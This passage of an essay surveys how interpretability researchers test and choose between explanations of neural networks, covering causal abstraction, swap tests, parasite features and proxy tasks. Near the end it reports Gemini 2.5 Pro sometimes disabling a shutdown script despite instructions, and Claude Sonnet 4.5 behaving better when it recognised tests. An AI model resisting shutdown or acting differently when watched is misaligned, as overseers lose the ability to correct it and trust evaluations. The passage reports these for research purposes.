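Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a different objection, that similarity doesn't settle what a model represents. They draw on a puzzle from Jerry Fodor, who gave the strict account of modules. Suppose an internal state is active when a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse is in view in poor light. One could say that the state represents dogs and its response to the horse is a mistake, or that it represents "dogs, or horses in poor light" and there is no mistake. The correlations are the same either way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

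A second network with the same pattern of activity doesn't help, because both descriptions fit it equally well. The difficulty of telling a detector for fur from one for dogs' bodies is a practical case of this problem. Landau and Keren argue that similarity tables are therefore compatible with a much weaker claim than the Platonic one, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also connect the puzzle to Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance. But that correction concerns whether two models resemble each other, not what either represents, so the puzzle would remain even if every reported similarity were genuine.

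One reply to the disjunction problem is to weaken the Platonic hypothesis. Landau and Keren grant that it can be read as a claim about shared statistical structure, which leaves open what the underlying reality is like. The disjunction problem does little to undermine this weaker claim, but the comparison with scientific theories getting closer to the truth no longer follows from the evidence.

A better reply comes from theories that tie content to function. Ruth Millikan holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it has this function because indicating such things helped earlier systems of its kind succeed. Neural networks did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea allows that learning can also give a state its function, if the state reliably helps the system succeed. What the state represents also depends on how other parts of the system use it. A state represents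 dogs, and misrepresents the horse, if the network came to rely on it because it correctly indicated dogs.

Researchers can partly test this. To check whether the feature responds to fur or to dogs, they could show two networks pictures of a fur coat and a hairless dog and record which picture activates the feature in each network. They could then ablate the feature and see whether each network gets worse at recognising dogs or at telling textures apart. Networks that agree on both tests have much more in common than networks that only have similar tables. No finite set of tests rules out every strange alternative, but the same is true when one person works out what another means by a word.

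### What agreement adds to the case for a kind

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a category is natural when the models would be unlikely to agree otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks a category is equally likely to be a natural kind or just a human convention found throughout the training text. A new model would have a 90% chance of representing the category if it is a natural kind, and an 80% chance if it is a convention. Finding it in the model then raises the probability that it is natural from 50% to only 53%. If the model's training data contained no human conventions, and the model had only a 10% chance of representing this one by accident, the same finding would raise the probability to 90%.

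Adding more models does not help in the first case. Ten models would bring the probability to 76% if they were independent, but models trained on much the same text are more like ten newspapers that rely on one news agency. For example, language models very probably agree on which dates belong to Leo, which traits go with it and which signs resemble it, because people have written about star signs at length and fairly consistently. This agreement is no evidence that being born in early August affects anyone's character.

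Better evidence would come from systems that learned a category in a different way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself without studying human games, and researchers have found that it represents some of the concepts human players use. It couldn't have picked these up from human writing. The shared rules of chess can explain the agreement, but here the rules are the relevant part of the world. If a concept helps both people and a program win under those rules, there is good reason to think it reflects how the game works.

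When models share nearly everything, disagreement between them can be more informative than agreement. If two networks with the same design and the same data divide up a subject differently but predict it equally well, more than one way of dividing it works. The single-token sums, where the result depended on the random seed, are close to this case, although some of those networks never learned to add properly.

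Agreement between models is better evidence about networks than about the world. The category "curve detector" is useful to a science of neural networks if what researchers learn about one curve detector holds for those in other networks, and repeatedly finding the same feature with the same connections is direct evidence that it does. The networks learned from similar pictures, but this doesn't matter as long as the claim covers only networks that did. A catalogue of features compiled from models trained on human text could be reliable for the next such model, but researchers would have to test it again on a model that learned mostly by trial and error.

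## Choosing between rival explanations of a network

Two teams can study the same network and publish explanations that cannot both be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe how Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though each explanation had looked valid. The two teams disagreed about a whole procedure, not just about the label for one feature, such as whether it responds to fur or to dogs.

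### Begin with the behaviour

Philosophers who study mechanisms recommend that a researcher first describe the phenomenon, including its errors and odd cases, then propose parts and what they do, and then intervene on those parts. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers neglect much of the first stage because they tend to contrast looking inside a model with testing its behaviour.

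Procedures that agree on right answers often produce different errors. Someone who adds 36 and 59 column by column and forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is 10 too low. A system that adds positions on circles, the largest with a period of 100, represents 45 and 145 identically, so some of its answers should be off by exactly 100. Researchers found errors of that size in Llama when they moved activity between prompts. Sorting a model's wrong answers by size could therefore provide evidence for or against a procedure before anyone examines the model's internals.

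Behaviour matters at the other stages too. It narrows the range of parts worth proposing, and researchers can learn what a part does from an ablation only by observing how the model's behaviour changes. Williams and colleagues recommend looking beyond benchmark scores for unexpected behaviour in edge cases, patterns in how an ability breaks down, and other signs of a specific algorithm.

### What makes an explanation good

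*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation in this field. The explanation must be about the model itself, not the method that picks words from the model's output or the system around it. It must also refer to things that exist inside the model, follow a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that a test could show to be false. Claude's statement that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 describes a chain of causes, and a test could refute it. But it fails the second condition, because researchers found no carrying when they traced the model's activity.

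They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activity, layer by layer. The school method of addition is behaviourally faithful to any model that adds correctly.

Several explanations may meet all four conditions. To choose among them, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take them from four traditions in the philosophy of science. These are the main ones:

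| Virtue | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the observations collected so far probable |
| Precision | Makes narrow predictions, so that many possible results would count against it |
| Prior probability | Fits what researchers already know |
| Co-explanation | Predicts several observations together better than it predicts each alone |
| Unification | Connects different observations in what it predicts, whatever the data turn out to be |
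| Consistency | Contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | Needs few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts observations that nobody had when it was proposed |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse overall if someone adjusts it |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about neural networks |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most useful for deciding between rivals. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

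log(accuracy) − complexity

If complexity and fit are both measured in bits, an extra clause that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the observations more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. The old label for the image classifier neuron, "cats or cars", is easy to vary, because anyone who learns that the neuron also fires for pool tables can add "or pool tables". The newer label, "V shapes", already covers pool tables, and it would have been hard to stretch to cover a dobermann's face if the neuron had fired for one.

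The formula is only as reliable as its measure of complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures can rank explanations differently. One account of how Llama represents numbers has four circles and a line, and another has six circles. The first has one fewer part, but that is little reason to believe it. Fruitfulness is a better test. If the circles with periods of 20 and 50 are real parts that the shorter account leaves out, disrupting them should cause errors that the shorter account does not predict.

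Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, unification and lawfulness. Of the four methods they compare, they think compact proofs take the most explanatory virtues into account. In that method, researchers use an explanation to prove a guarantee about a model's performance, and a better explanation allows a shorter proof.

All this assumes that people could understand the right explanation if they found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. They are hopeful because a network can generalise only by picking up regularities, and regularities make a short description possible. But a short description may still be hard to understand,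 and they give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no clearer.

### Swapping in a value from another sum

Checking explanatory faithfulness requires a test of the intermediate steps, which the theory of causal abstraction provides. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

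*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. Suppose a researcher thinks the network first works out a + b, stores it in a particular group of neurons, and then adds c. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activity of that group. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the group's activity with the recording. If the group stores a + b, the network will add 9 to 3 and answer 12 instead of 6.

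An answer of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each number in the second sum is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so swapping in any two of them adds 6. The sum 4 + 6 + 9 would be a better choice.

| What the neurons store | Answer to 1 + 2 + 3 with activity from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer to 1 + 2 + 3 with activity from 4 + 6 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
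| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network to match the algorithm for every pair of inputs. With three numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs, so researchers usually test a sample and report the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the test to GPT-2 small, with numbers from 1 to 10, and compared rival models of what each layer stores: the separate numbers, one of the three partial sums, or the total.

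A swap can show whether the network uses the information that a probe finds, which the probe alone can't. The neurons that store a + b might also carry information about c, which a probe could read. If the network used that information, the swap would bring in part of the other sum's c and the answer would be wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that the theory also covers mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given part of the network.

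Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the logical steps the researchers had proposed. An older kind of network got 46% right and showed no sign of those steps.

### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR is a function of two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another checks for "a without b" and "b without a", and outputs 1 if it finds either. Both algorithms give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs.

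Swapping intermediate results between inputs can distinguish the two algorithms. If we run the first algorithm on 0 and 0 but replace the result of its "at least one" check with the result for 1 and 1, its answer changes to 1. In the second algorithm, both checks fail for 0 and 0 and for 1 and 1, so swapping their results between these inputs never changes the answer.

Swaps do not always reveal which algorithm a network uses, because different algorithms can pass every swap. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could search them almost exhaustively. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. A failed swap counts against an algorithm only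 in the place where the researcher looked for it, and the same algorithm may pass elsewhere in the network.

They also searched in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then interpreting the neurons in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The median number of explanations was 38 in networks with two neurons per layer and 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one.

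These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. Circuits that differ by one spare neuron also count separately. The standard for circuits was also lenient, because a circuit that can do the task when run alone may not be what the intact network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. But none of these points accounts for the two algorithms that both passed the swap test.

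It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They had expected this because a network that computes more functions should have fewer spare neurons. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

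### Maps that fit anything

In larger networks, a step such as a + b may be spread over many neurons that also do other things. Researchers therefore use a trained map, like those in the tests for separable functions, to convert the neurons' activations into new coordinates, and swap those coordinates instead of neurons. How much the swap proves depends on which maps they allow.

Philosophers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Critics replied that this condition was far too easy to satisfy. Even a reasonable mapping can change what a system seems to store. Suppose a system computes whether a equals b, whether c equals d, and whether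 those two answers agree. If it stores the first and third answers, someone could just as well describe it as storing the first and second, since any two of the answers determine the other. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which descriptions to accept are best explored through generalisation and prediction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

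- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
- Every input produces different activity in every layer.
- Some pattern of activity in each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

A flexible enough map can make a network appear to implement an algorithm even if it doesn't, roughly because each input produces its own pattern of activity in the network. The map can identify the input from that pattern, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce activity that makes the network give the same output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

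Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. In one task, a text mentions Juana and Kristi, then has Kristi give something away, and the model must name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second and answers with the other. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly on it from the start of training, while the scores of linear maps rose as the model learned.

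These results support two precautions from the tests for separable functions: allowing only certain kinds of map, such as linear ones, and testing the map on new inputs. Flexible maps did well on new examples with names from their training data but failed when the names were new. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in relevant ways, such as the names they use.

### Linear maps can mislead too

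Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even a map limited to rotations or other linear maps can find steps that a network doesn't take. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly but also has a neuron, unused by the rest of the model, that encodes whether the subject is a man or a woman.

Suppose the unused neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. A second neuron is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" whenever that neuron is positive. The map's coordinates are the sum of the two neurons' values and the second value minus the first.

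| Sentence and change | Unused neuron | Number neuron | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man…" | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | is |
| "The woman…" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | is |
| "The man…" with the woman's sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |
| "The woman…" with the man's sum | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | is |

Swapping in the woman's sum produces "are" and swapping in the man's produces "is", because the swap carries the gender signal into the neuron for number. These two swaps alone would wrongly suggest that the model chooses its verb by the subject's gender. Requiring a rotation would not have prevented this, because the sum and the difference are the original coordinates rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged.

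The false explanation in this imaginary case is easy to detect. It wrongly predicts the behaviour of the unaltered model, which writes "is" for both sentences, and setting the unused neuron to zero changes nothing. Real cases may be less obvious. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in trained models for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Such features combine two kinds of direction, both of which seem to be common. One kind distinguishes the inputs but plays no part in the task, like the best predictors of motion and colour described earlier. The other kind changes the output when pushed, such as a direction that adds a constant to the answer of a sum.

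Ablating the direction that distinguishes the inputs is therefore a useful extra check. If ablating it alone has no effect, the swap probably worked by a route that the network doesn't normally use. The check is not conclusive, because other parts of the network may compensate for the ablation.

Some researchers would not mind if an intervention worked by an unusual route. In an earlier dispute over swaps that activate dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation could still predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a fair defence if they claim only control, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model works without intervention.

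### Matching the claim to the test

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from February, argue that researchers should say exactly which causal claim they are making. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs, and apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: activity in this layer predicts whether the model will refuse.
- Intervention: changing this activity makes the model refuse more often on the prompts tested.
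- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which the model answered, changing the activity would have made it refuse.

Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. The intervention also doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, because other routes through the network might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the change would work against new tricks for getting round it.

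In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes", so part of the gap between claims and evidence may come from how people in the field usually write.

Their main proposal is that researchers state which rival explanations their evidence cannot separate. They compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays, no amount of analysis will show whether a feature represents cheerfulness or holidays. A few gloomy texts about holidays would help more than another million cheerful ones. The three-number sums have the same problem on a small scale, since repeating the test with 4,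 5 and 6 would never distinguish a + b from b + c.

### Patchwork networks

The philosopher David Freeborn doubts that a network usually has a single procedure to find, though people searching for the right explanation usually assume it does. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn says that a system understands something when it contains a model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to what it represents and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is only weakly unified.

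Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that a network can fit its data in many ways, and that training usually reaches a patchwork of local solutions first. Once the network predicts well enough, training puts little pressure on it to replace the patchwork with something more general. A unified solution typically appears only if training strongly favours simplicity and the subject has a regularity to discover. Freeborn's example is modular arithmetic, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. A network may begin by memorising answers and later learn an algorithm that respects the symmetries of the problem, such as the fact that adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other never changes the answer.

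The evidence on addition is mixed. One small network learned addition twice, and Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two separate paths, but Llama uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months. Freeborn's thesis allows for both outcomes, so it is hard to refute unless someone can say in advance how much pressure towards simplicity is enough to make separate parts merge. Researchers could train copies of one network under increasing pressure and see whether its parts merge at a predictable point.

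Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that simple mathematical laws of training are already emerging. They expect interpretability to be the biology of deep learning, with their theory as its physics. The two views are compatible because these laws mostly concern averages over a whole network. For example, a law that predicts how error falls as a model grows could hold whether the model does addition in one way or five.

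If a network is a patchwork, two rival explanations may each be right for different inputs. A score of 80% on the swap test could mean that an algorithm describes the network perfectly on four-fifths of inputs and not at all on the rest, or that it fits all inputs only approximately. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting which swaps fail. *Combining Causal Models* addresses the problem of algorithms that fit only partly by using several together.

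### Judging explanations by their use

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had stopped aiming to completely reverse-engineer networks. Its post, *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, proposes measuring progress by proxy tasks. These are concrete problems that researchers can test on current models and that stand in for a larger goal, such as catching a model that deceives its users.

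The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activity, which raised the rate to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

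The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. It had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reconstruct activity more accurately with fewer features, and felt that it had learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Autoencoders were better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. Because of these findings, the team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

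It also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team had begun with the behaviour, as philosophers of mechanism advise, and did not need to examine the network's internals.

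Even when explanations are useful, we need to choose between them. For the 8% figure to show how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, subtracting the direction must have removed the suspicion and done little else. If it also weakened the model's restraint, some of the bad behaviour came from the intervention. One way to check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether the rate of bad behaviour rises as much. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

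The team accepts much of this. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. It also counts testing a prediction from an explanation as a proxy task, so it has not abandoned understanding as an aim. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where researchers should spend their time. One commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be used. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It advises them to check after a fixed period, often about two weeks, whether their ideas help with anything concrete.

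If Freeborn is right that networks are patchworks, complete reverse-engineering would be harder, which supports the team's decision. But success on one task would also be a less reliable guide to success on the next, because a different part of the patchwork might handle it. The proxy tasks would therefore have to cover many more situations.
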